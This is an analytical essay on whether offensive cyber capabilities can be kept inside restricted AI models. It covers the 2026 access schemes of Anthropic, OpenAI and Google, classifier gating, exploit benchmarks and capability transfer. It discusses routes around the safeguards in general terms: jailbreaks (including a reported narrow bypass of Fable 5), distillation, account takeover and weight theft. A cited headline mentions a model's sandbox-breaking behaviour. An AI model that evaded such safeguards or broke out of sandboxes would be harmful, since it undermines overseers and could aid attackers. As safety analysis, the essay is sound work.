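# Can offensive cyber skills be confined to a restricted AI model?

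## The argument for putting offensive cyber skills in a restricted model

AI models that write software can also search it for security flaws and, increasingly, turn those flaws into working attacks. During 2026, three leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, adopted much the same approach to this problem. Each keeps its strongest offensive cyber abilities for a restricted model. This is a model, or a version of one, that only vetted users may use for offensive cyber work. Anyone may use the general-access model, which has safeguards against dangerous requests. "Offensive" covers work by criminals and spies, and also by security staff who attack their own systems, with permission, to find weaknesses.

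Confining offensive cyber skills to a restricted model is worthwhile only if people outside the vetted group cannot get the same skills another way. They might combine several models, run an open-weight model, or train a new model on an existing model's outputs.

### Why developers do not simply block dangerous requests

Most offensive cyber skills are dual-use, meaning they help both defenders and attackers. Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a model to check the shop's code, and the model finds a flaw in the payment page. The programmer can then fix the flaw, but a thief with a copy of the code could ask the same question and use the answer to break in. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from either a defender or an attacker. The word "my" is weak evidence that the code belongs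 to the user, since anyone can download open-source software and paste it in.

A developer that judges requests by their wording alone must therefore either turn away some defenders or help some attackers. OpenAI concedes that earlier restrictions got in the way of good-faith work. In a post on widening access to its own restricted model, Anthropic called it "a major challenge" to make safeguards both strong and precise enough for a field with helpful and destructive uses. Vetting eases the problem by adding evidence about the person asking. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described OpenAI's policy as a move away from limiting what models can do and towards checking who gets the most sensitive abilities.

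Offensive cyber skills could greatly help both defenders and attackers. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, one of its restricted models, to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and reported them to Google. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) also reports more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, each of which could give an intruder more control over a machine. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* cites an Anthropic test in which its Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. But some security experts told Axios that many of the flaws AI tools report are neither new nor easy to exploit, so a raw count of findings probably overstates both the danger and the benefit.

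### Terms

Vulnerability finding means locating a software flaw that someone could abuse. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into working code that abuses it, which can be much harder. OpenAI measures exploit development with tests such as ExploitGym, in which a model is given a known flaw and must produce a working attack in a sealed environment.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, from first entry to final goal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra had completed every test in the hardest range run by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. Astra is OpenAI's general flagship, not one of its cyber models. An older general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every test in the same range.

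Uplift is what a tool lets someone do beyond what they could do with everything else available to them. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift, however alarming its answers look. A model's uplift also shrinks as other tools catch up with it.

A gate is any control that limits who can use a skill, by vetting users, blocking requests, or both. A safety classifier, a separate AI system that detects and stops dangerous requests or answers, usually does the blocking. Some gates use fallback, which means they send a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, so that an innocent user whose request is blocked still gets an answer. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for a single kind of question, while a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful tasks.

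Recombination means regaining a restricted skill from sources that the access restriction doesn't cover. Those sources might be several general-access models, each doing part of the work, or one such model together with ordinary security software and a competent person. They might include an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone can run or retrain it without the developer's controls. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it takes on some of the other's abilities. This requires access to the other model's outputs but not its parameters.

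### How restricted models arose in 2026

OpenAI moved first, launching Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February. The scheme checked the identity of people who wanted to use OpenAI's models for riskier security work. It launched alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's most capable model for such work.

In April Anthropic went further, giving Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations under the name Project Glasswing. It warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that a wide release would be too dangerous. OpenAI responded the same month with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for the most thoroughly checked members of its own scheme. It planned to extend the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Both companies thought access should be restricted, but they disagreed about how many people should have it. Fouad Matin, a cyber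 researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody "should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in security.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that pass cyber requests to an older model, while Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that US export controls soon interrupted access to both, and that access returned by 1 July.

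The pattern has since become standard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the current pair on 9 November. They are again a single model with two sets of safeguards, and organisations can now apply for the Mythos version. OpenAI's latest restricted model is GPT-6 Cyber. Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026) reported on 5 November that only a small number of approved customers would have it at first. By 1 December, OpenAI (2026) was also offering it to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, is due there soon.

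Google adopted this approach later. In September it opened the Fairwind Program, which Flynn (2026) introduced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* as a limited-access scheme for governments and trusted partners. Google then released its next models to vetted defenders first. They got Gemini 4 Argon at the start of October, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, and Gemini 4 Carbon at the end of the month.

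### Five premises

The argument for these programmes is that defenders need the strongest tools but attackers would do serious harm with them, so developers should give the tools only to defenders. This can work only if five things are true.

1. The gate admits only those it should. This fails if an impostor passes the vetting, if a thief takes over an approved account, or if a jailbreak persuades a general-access model to do what its safeguards forbid.

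2. The dangerous skill can be separated from general skill. A model that writes and repairs complicated software has to understand how software breaks. If that understanding is most of what an attacker needs, a developer can hold back the offensive skill only by making the public model worse at ordinary programming, or by leaving the skill in and relying on the safeguards to cover it.

3. Nobody can rebuild the skill by combining things outside the gate. Each request may be harmless by itself and each model may behave as its developer intended, and the sum may still be an attack.

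4. The skill is not available elsewhere. One open-weight model of equal ability would be enough to make this false, and so would a rival company with a laxer gate.

5. Nobody can copy the skill out through a model's answers. If distillation works well enough, every answer that passes the gate is also teaching material for a model that has no gate at all.

The developers' own accounts already give some reason to doubt the second premise. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so only safeguards keep the public from using its offensive skills. OpenAI gives its cyber models extra training, but much of the difference between them and its general models is in which requests they refuse. In OpenAI's test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, while the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed only 1.5%. But Sol already had at least the exploit-development part of the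 skill. When OpenAI lifted some of Sol's safeguards and gave both models a hard exploit-development test, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard limit on the number of steps.

The premises also differ in how much control a developer has over them. A developer can improve its own vetting and classifiers, and it can monitor its own traffic for attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic gives such monitoring as one reason for keeping records of all use of its Mythos-class models for 30 days. But a developer cannot monitor the part of a job that someone does on another company's model, or control whether a rival publishes the parameters of an equally capable model. Even as OpenAI launched its scheme in February, it predicted that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, which is close to predicting that the fourth premise will fail.

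A premise can also hold for one skill and fail for another. Small public models might find vulnerabilities nearly as well as a restricted model but still be very bad at carrying an attack through a defended network. In that case, restricting vulnerability finding would achieve little, but restricting the ability to carry out a whole attack might still be effective.

### Three meanings of "prevent"

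OpenAI expected others to make its access restrictions redundant. Why it built them anyway depends on what they are supposed to prevent, and "prevent" has at least three meanings in this debate.

In the strictest sense, preventing recombination means that no one without access to the restricted model can regain the skill, however much they spend or however long they try. Almost no one defends restricted models by claiming they achieve this. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely.

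A more modest aim is to make recombination so expensive that it deters most people, or so laborious that the developer notices it in time. Anthropic's stated goal for Fable 5 is that any remaining jailbreaks should be "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone uses them at scale. A company can detect someone who spends weeks trying to get past its safeguards, because the attempts leave a trail on its computers. It has no such trail when someone runs an open-weight model on private hardware, so only the expense stands in the way. That expense may be a real obstacle, since running models of this class takes a great deal of computing power. It might persuade a criminal gang to spend its money elsewhere, but it probably wouldn't deter a government's intelligence service.

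The last meaning is delay. Attackers will get the skill later than defenders, who can use the time to fix what the restricted model finds. Google and OpenAI both rely mainly on this argument. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises its partners "a critical head start", and OpenAI writes of a "narrowing window" in which to put its models in defenders' hands before attackers use such abilities at scale. If the aim is delay, OpenAI's forecast about open-weight models is consistent with restricting access and is the reason to hurry.

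A premise may fail in the strict sense and still hold in the others. Suppose an open-weight model matches today's restricted models a year from now. The premise that the skill is not available elsewhere is then false for good if the aim was to make recombination impossible, but if the aim was delay, it held for a year, which may have been enough. Or suppose a universal jailbreak exists, but takes a skilled team hundreds of hours to find and stops working once the developer sees it in use. The premise that the gate admits only the people it should is then strictly false, but the gate still keeps out nearly everyone who tries to get around it.

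The weaker meanings of "confined" are easier to satisfy but offer less protection. Delay helps only if defenders use it. Finding a flaw with a restricted model protects nobody until someone writes a repair and the owners of the affected machines install it. Mythos needed 31 minutes in Anthropic's Windows test, which gives an idea of how quickly an attacker with equal tools could build an exploit once a flaw is public. Developers can renew the delay by giving defenders a stronger model every few months, as OpenAI did in April, August and November. Attackers would then always be a generation behind, but that would help little at a hospital whose systems are several years out of date.

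## How developers divide access, and who is let in

The first of the five premises is that developers give restricted access only to users who should have it. How much a failure would matter depends on what that access provides, and developers have divided their models in three ways.

### Three ways to divide a model

Anthropic runs Fable and Mythos on the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the first pair calls them two configurations of one model, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November versions differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic therefore restricts the answers public users can get, but leaves the offensive skills in the model they use. A Fable user who got past the cyber safeguards would have access to the cyber skills of Mythos.

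To see how much skill the safeguards cover, Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with them switched off. One of the tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches, from causing a crash to running its own code. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 milestones when the testing software prompted it to keep trying. Opus 4.8, the next most capable model that Anthropic offered the public, averaged 5.56.

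The two models were closer at finding flaws. When they searched open-source projects without hints, Mythos 5 caused a memory error in 80.0% of targets and Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. Given a description of a known flaw, Mythos 5 reproduced it in 83.8% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 78.1%. Fable's safeguards therefore withhold mainly exploit development from the public, and to a smaller extent vulnerability finding.

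OpenAI instead offers vetted users a variant of its general model, such as GPT-6 Cyber, that it has tuned to refuse less. This design restricts access partly by training the public model to refuse some requests. OpenAI said in February that it had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal credentials, and that automated monitors also looked for suspicious activity. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse, so the two designs overlap.

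Someone who got past the safeguards on OpenAI's general model would gain that model's cyber skills, but not whatever the extra cyber training added to GPT-5.6-Cyber. That may not be much of a loss, since GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards lifted did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at exploit development.

The third design is a general model with no special training in cyber tasks. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 comes close to this. Anthropic says it did not optimise Sonnet 5 for cyber work and that any cyber skill the model has probably comes from its general abilities. An attacker would gain less from jailbreaking Sonnet 5 than Mythos 5, which is much stronger at cyber tasks. But Anthropic still gave Sonnet 5 safeguards like those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, so the company evidently doesn't assume that a model without special cyber training has no cyber skill.

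Putting two sets of safeguards on one model lets Anthropic change what public and vetted users can each do without training a new model. It can also set access separately for each subject. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to offer biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones still in place. Its cyber programme lifts the cyber safeguards and keeps those for biology and chemistry.

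A drawback is that anyone who stole the weights would get all of the model's abilities at once. In its assessment of biological weapons, Anthropic judged that a determined and well-resourced state could have "a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights, which also hold its cyber skills.

### What happens to a request

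Fable's safeguards first screen all traffic with a probe that reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. If the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, a safety classifier examines it, and the two results together determine whether to block it. The classifier may be limited to flagged conversations because it is itself a language model, and running it on every conversation would presumably take much more computing power. Anthropic weighted the classifier's training towards long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because it believes such tasks are how widespread abuse would happen.

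A blocked request usually goes to an Opus model. Anthropic's own apps do this automatically and notify the user. Developers who build Fable into their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted for fallback to another model. Fable 5 sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still does so for cyber requests but sends blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5.

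Anthropic relies on this arrangement to justify releasing Fable 5. Its classifiers fired consistently in every cyber test, so Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that the release gave no cyber uplift over a model the public already had. In ExploitBench the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average, which suggests that they usually needed some of the work as evidence before they could flag it. However, these were ordinary test runs in which nobody tried to hide the purpose, and disguised exploit development is much harder to recognise.

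Anthropic trains the classifiers to sort cyber requests into four published categories. One category, prohibited use, covers acts that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system. The classifiers should block all of it, including a few techniques that defenders regularly use.

High-risk dual use is the daily work of professional security testers, who break into a client's network with permission, see how far they can get once inside, and write exploits. This work differs from crime only in who does it and who authorised it. A classifier can't check that, so Fable 5 blocks this category too. Anthropic expects to keep blocking it until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows are acting in good faith.

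Low-risk dual use includes scanning systems open to the internet and finding flaws that other tools would find anyway. Anthropic expects to let many of these requests through but still blocks a large fraction. Benign use, which should pass, includes secure programming, fixing known flaws, responding to break-ins and taking malicious software apart to see how it works.

Some of the blocking in the last two categories is deliberate. Anthropic uses what it calls a "safety margin", which means the classifiers block any request that doesn't look very clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which lets fewer dangerous requests through but also blocks more harmless ones.

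Anthropic decides which vulnerabilities Fable 5 may find by considering what other widely available models can find. Fable 5 should refuse to find flaws that those models can't. If many of them could find a flaw, Anthropic would rather Fable 5 found it too, so that someone can fix it. The limit therefore moves as other models improve. It moved with Fable 5.1, which, according to its system card, allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 does. This links the first premise to the fourth, that the skill is not available elsewhere, because Anthropic has less reason to restrict the skill as it becomes more widely available.

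The 30-day record of all traffic on Mythos-class models also covers customers who reach the models through another company's platform. Anthropic says that it won't train new models on the data, that it logs all employee access to it, and that it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* makes an exception for organisations that are already exempt from data retention, which can use the restricted models for internal work without any retention. Only these organisations can currently join on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running AI models, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags. If a thief took over one of their accounts, Anthropic would have few records of how it had been used.

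### Attempts to get past the safeguards

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Participants spent more than 1,000 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. Specialist testing organisations hadn't found one for long tasks either, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Another partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. Anthropic also tested its models with an automated attacker. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier public models on short and mostly simple tasks, and Anthropic had seen no jailbreak succeed on complex, realistic ones.

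The institute's partial success probably deserves more weight than the 1,000 hours that other testers spent without success. If one skilled team can get part of the way in a short time, those hours may reflect the testers' skill more than the strength of the safeguards. The results fit Anthropic's verdict that breaking the safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". They are good evidence that a casual criminal would fail, but much weaker evidence about an intelligence service with the institute's skill and months to spend.

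An attacker may need only a narrow jailbreak that covers the task at hand, not a universal one. Soon after the launch, an outside report described a narrow bypass of Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, and trained an improved classifier to block it. The company now has a standing program for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks. Flaws in the safeguards may therefore be fixed soon after someone reports them, but an attacker who finds one has good reason to keep it secret.

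Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer requests than its predecessor. Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust.

### Who gets in

Attackers could use a jailbreak to bypass access restrictions, or they could try to get approved by posing as legitimate users. How easy that is depends on how many people a developer admits and what it requires of them. Anthropic and OpenAI started with very different policies.

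OpenAI wanted broad access, and by April it was planning for thousands of members. When it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February, it argued that the world should adopt strong cyber tools quickly and that they could help organisations of every size. It offered $10 million in credits to speed up defensive work. But even at launch, it had an invitation-only programme for researchers who needed more permissive models.

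Anthropic began Project Glasswing with about 50 organisations (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). It then added about 150 more, in 15 countries according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*. It gave priority to providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. At the time of the expansion, Anthropic said it was being cautious because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. By June it considered Fable 5's safeguards ready.

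The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described "selective access" as their common strategy. It noted that, as a result, security firms now compete on which models they are allowed to use, as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. OpenAI had objected to picking winners, but it too now releases its strongest models to a few approved customers first, as it did with GPT-6 Cyber.

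Anthropic widened access in stages. In August it added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, as it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had given vetted teams looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models, forming an enlarged Cyber Verification Program.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) argues for wider access because the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work" and defenders need the strongest tools. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were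 rated high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times larger, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of partners. These results support the case for wider access, since organisations outside the programme probably also have many flaws that they don't know about.

The new programme has three tiers, and each includes the Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
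|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | 25 | None set |

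Anthropic asks for the most proof for the access tier that allows the most dangerous work. An individual who wants Defense Access needs a government photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their security work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for a flaw it found. A small firm without these must show at least a year of business registration, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and recent evidence of client work. Someone with a stolen passport might get Defense Access, but that tier doesn't allow exploit development, the skill that most clearly separates Mythos from the public models.

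Attackers may find it easier to steal an approved user's account than to get a fake user approved. Anthropic requires multi-factor authentication, so a password alone is not enough to log in. Members must also replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Defense members must stop using long-lived keys and use a login method that resists phishing. Anthropic's software enforces the rules on keys. Organisations attest that they have other controls in place, such as the background checks required for the two higher tiers.

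The number of accounts with access also matters, because someone could steal any of them. Red Team and Specialized members can add only people on the team named in their application. On a Team plan, Anthropic's subscription for groups, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

These rules make it harder for the wrong people to get in, but we can't tell from the rules alone how often they do, and a careful impostor would look much like any other member.

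Anthropic also shares some of the benefit of its restricted models without vetting each user. Pogorelec reports that customers on its Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security even if they are outside the verification programme. The product scans a customer's code, watches for changes and tracks whether each flaw is fixed. Similarly, security companies can apply to build defensive products on the restricted models if their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products whose customers can prompt the model themselves.

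This control narrows what a user can ask for, so it depends less on knowing who the user is. It suits vulnerability finding much better than it would suit exploit development, since few customers need a finished exploit. But the dual-use problem remains, because a list of flaws in widely used open-source code is useful to whoever holds it.

### What the safeguards cost defenders

When Fable 5 came out, its safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affect some kinds of work much more than others. The testing company Vals AI ran Fable 5 with fallback switched on, then rescored the results with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took Fable 5 from second place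 to 94th. Those questions test science, so the result is limited evidence about the cyber classifiers in particular, but a security team would face much the same problem, because most of its work falls in the area that the safeguards cover.

Fallback to a weaker model reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. On Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the weaker model may not account for the whole gap.

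Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. Anthropic had said in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions with Fable 5.1 and, for some users, about 60% fewer on cybersecurity. Early tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If both cyber reductions applied evenly to the same users, Fable 5.2 would block about a sixth as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did, but this is a rough guide at best because the samples differ.

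A developer can block fewer requests by training a classifier to tell harmless requests from harmful ones more accurately, or by deciding to allow more. Anthropic has done both. For biology, it rewrote the classifier's definitions of allowed and forbidden content with advice from outside experts, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests. For cybersecurity, part of the change in Fable 5.1 was a decision to let people search source code for flaws. That decision does not weaken security if other public models were already finding the same flaws, but if Fable finds subtler ones, the public now has some of the restricted skill.

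In an earlier review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argues that complaints about Fable 5 wrongly compared it with Mythos, when "The alternative is Opus." Without strict safeguards, Mowshowitz reasons, Anthropic would not have released Fable, and users would have had Opus for all of their work instead of a twentieth of it. This is a good answer to a programmer who occasionally runs into the classifiers.

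Fable gives defenders without vetted access roughly what Opus gives, while defenders inside the programme have Mythos. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Anthropic chose which results to publish, so they may overstate Mythos's advantage, but even a modest gap matters to the people responsible for code containing the missed bugs.

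Such a defender can apply, and approval is sometimes quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, under the older scheme. Reviews for the Red Team tier now take longer than the two-week target because of high demand, and approved members still run into some blocks on work their tier allows. Even two days is a long wait for a company that has just found an intruder in its network. Fable's classifiers should allow incident response without any vetting, but because of the safety margin they will sometimes block it.

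## Whether offensive skill can be kept out of a generally capable model

Fable needs its classifiers because it has the same offensive skills as Mythos. A public model that had never acquired those skills would need much lighter safeguards, and an attacker who jailbroke it would gain little. The second premise is that developers can build such a model without making it worse at ordinary programming. They could try to delete the skills from a finished model, which is a separate research field, or leave cyber tasks out of the training. Anthropic has done the latter with several of its public models and has published their test results beside those of Mythos.

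### Capability transfer

Capability transfer is skill at one task that comes from training on others. A model that practises repairing software learns to follow data through a program and to notice where the programmer assumed something that isn't always true. Finding vulnerabilities takes the same skills. If transfer is strong, a developer can leave every security exercise out of training and still end up with a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities.

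The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw the cyber skills first observed in Mythos Preview as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Mythos Preview had improved at much more than security, and Anthropic's system card described "a striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. AISI tests models on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert-level tasks, slightly ahead of Mythos Preview.

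Similar scores from two companies' models are only weak evidence of transfer, because both companies may have trained their models on cyber tasks. Models whose developer says it avoided such training provide a better test.

### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic first tried to selectively reduce a model's cyber skills while training Opus 4.7. It then avoided cyber training for Opus 4.8, released in late May, and Opus 5, released on 24 July. Anthropic writes that it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and that any skill the model has at them probably comes from general improvements.

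The qualification "deliberately" is important because Opus 5 learned partly from public web pages, and the web is full of security advisories, repaired code and accounts of old attacks. Anthropic filters its training data but doesn't claim to have removed all of this material. So although Opus 5's training included no planned exercises in breaking software, the model had presumably read a lot about how others do it.

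### What the tests measure

Anthropic ran five tests on Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off. The scores therefore show what each model can do, which is more than the public could get from it. Anthropic reports that on one test, ExploitGym, Opus 5 did substantially better than Opus 4.8 and approached Mythos 5 under a two-hour limit. The table below gives the scores on the other four.

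OSS-Fuzz is the only one of the four that requires a model to find flaws itself, with no hint about where they are. Anthropic named it after a Google project that automatically tests widely used open-source software, and it covers about 830 entry points in 228 such programs. Anthropic grades the result on a five-step scale, from causing a memory error to taking control of what the program does next, which is a complete exploit. Any score above zero means the model found a flaw.

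In the Firefox 147 test, which Anthropic developed with Mozilla, a model starts from 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 found in that version of the browser. It must identify which crashes are useful and build an exploit from one of them. Each model gets 250 attempts. Mozilla has since fixed the flaws, and the test leaves out the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, so even a successful exploit would not be a working attack on a Firefox user.

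ExploitBench gives a model ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine described earlier. In a full exploit, the model reaches the last milestone and runs arbitrary code.

CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can plan and carry out a whole operation in which each stage depends on the ones before. The security company Irregular built the benchmark's simulated networks, which include employees and monitoring that reacts to intruders. Irregular wrote the scenarios from scratch and keeps them private, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Anthropic used nine of the scenarios.

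The last column of the table is calculated from Anthropic's figures. It shows the share of the gap between Opus 4.8's score and Mythos 5's that Opus 5 closed.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, at least partial exploit | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
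| Firefox 147, full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found flaws almost exactly as often as Mythos 5 but produced fewer than a third as many complete exploits. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* drew the same contrast when Opus 5 came out.

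In the Firefox tests, Opus 5 could nearly always start an exploit but often failed to produce one that worked. It got at least partway in 218 attempts and finished 131 of them (60%), while Mythos 5 got at least partway in 225 and finished 221 (98%). Opus 4.8 finished 13% of the attempts in which it got at least partway. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 likewise passed almost as many milestones on average as Mythos 5 but reached the last one less often.

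Even so, exploit development improved greatly without deliberate training. Opus 4.8 produced 2 full exploits on ExploitBench, and Opus 5, released about eight weeks later, produced 99. If Anthropic's account of its training is right, targeted cyber exercises can't explain this rise. Opus 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at nearly everything, with the largest gains in agentic coding, computer use and long office tasks. Long, self-directed programming work is probably good practice for writing exploits, which also takes many failed attempts and careful debugging.

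The evidence on finding flaws is weaker than it looks, partly because Anthropic's own figures are inconsistent. Its June system card for Mythos 5 puts Opus 4.8's success rate on OSS-Fuzz at 61.5%, but its July card puts it at 38.5%. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one card may have reported the failure rate as the success rate. Opus 5 closed at least 97% of the gap on either figure, but the gap is less than half as wide with the June figure.

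Scores for finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz may also have a ceiling near 80%. Mythos 5.1, the next restricted model, was clearly better than Mythos 5 at exploit development. Anthropic reports that it completed 98.0% of the Firefox attempts and 17 exploits on OSS-Fuzz, and that 222 of its 410 runs on ExploitBench ended in a full exploit. Yet it found flaws in only 78.7% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, slightly fewer than Mythos 5 or Opus 5. Flaws in the remaining fifth may be out of reach under the test's conditions. If so, the test can show that these models find ordinary flaws equally well, but not whether one is better at finding subtle ones.

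Tests that were too easy have hidden a real difference between models before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar at first partly because scores on many of the tests used to compare them were close to the maximum. On harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, Mythos Preview was then much better at developing exploits. Anthropic had found the same problem in April, when no public exploit test was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's ability.

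Newer results suggest that Mythos keeps a lead in finding harder flaws. When Anthropic tested whether the models could rediscover published vulnerabilities, Opus 5.5 missed about 340 and Mythos 5.2 missed about 190. Some of these vulnerabilities may have appeared in the models' training data, though that would probably have helped both.

Firefox provides evidence from software in daily use. Pogorelec quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying that each round of work with Claude models had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". Even so, he said, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's "vulnerability discovery metrics" across their scanning campaigns. Mozilla works closely with Anthropic, and "metrics" could mean several things, but a test stuck at 80% would not have shown this improvement.

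Anthropic also cites the Firefox test as evidence that Opus 5 finds vulnerabilities nearly as well as Mythos 5. This evidence is less convincing because the models start with crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. A model partly succeeds by choosing a promising crash and gaining some control over the program, which is the beginning of exploit development.

So transfer seems to give a general model most of the ability to find common flaws. It gives less of the ability to find flaws that repeated searches have missed, and even less of the ability to finish an exploit.

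### Why AISI found no gap

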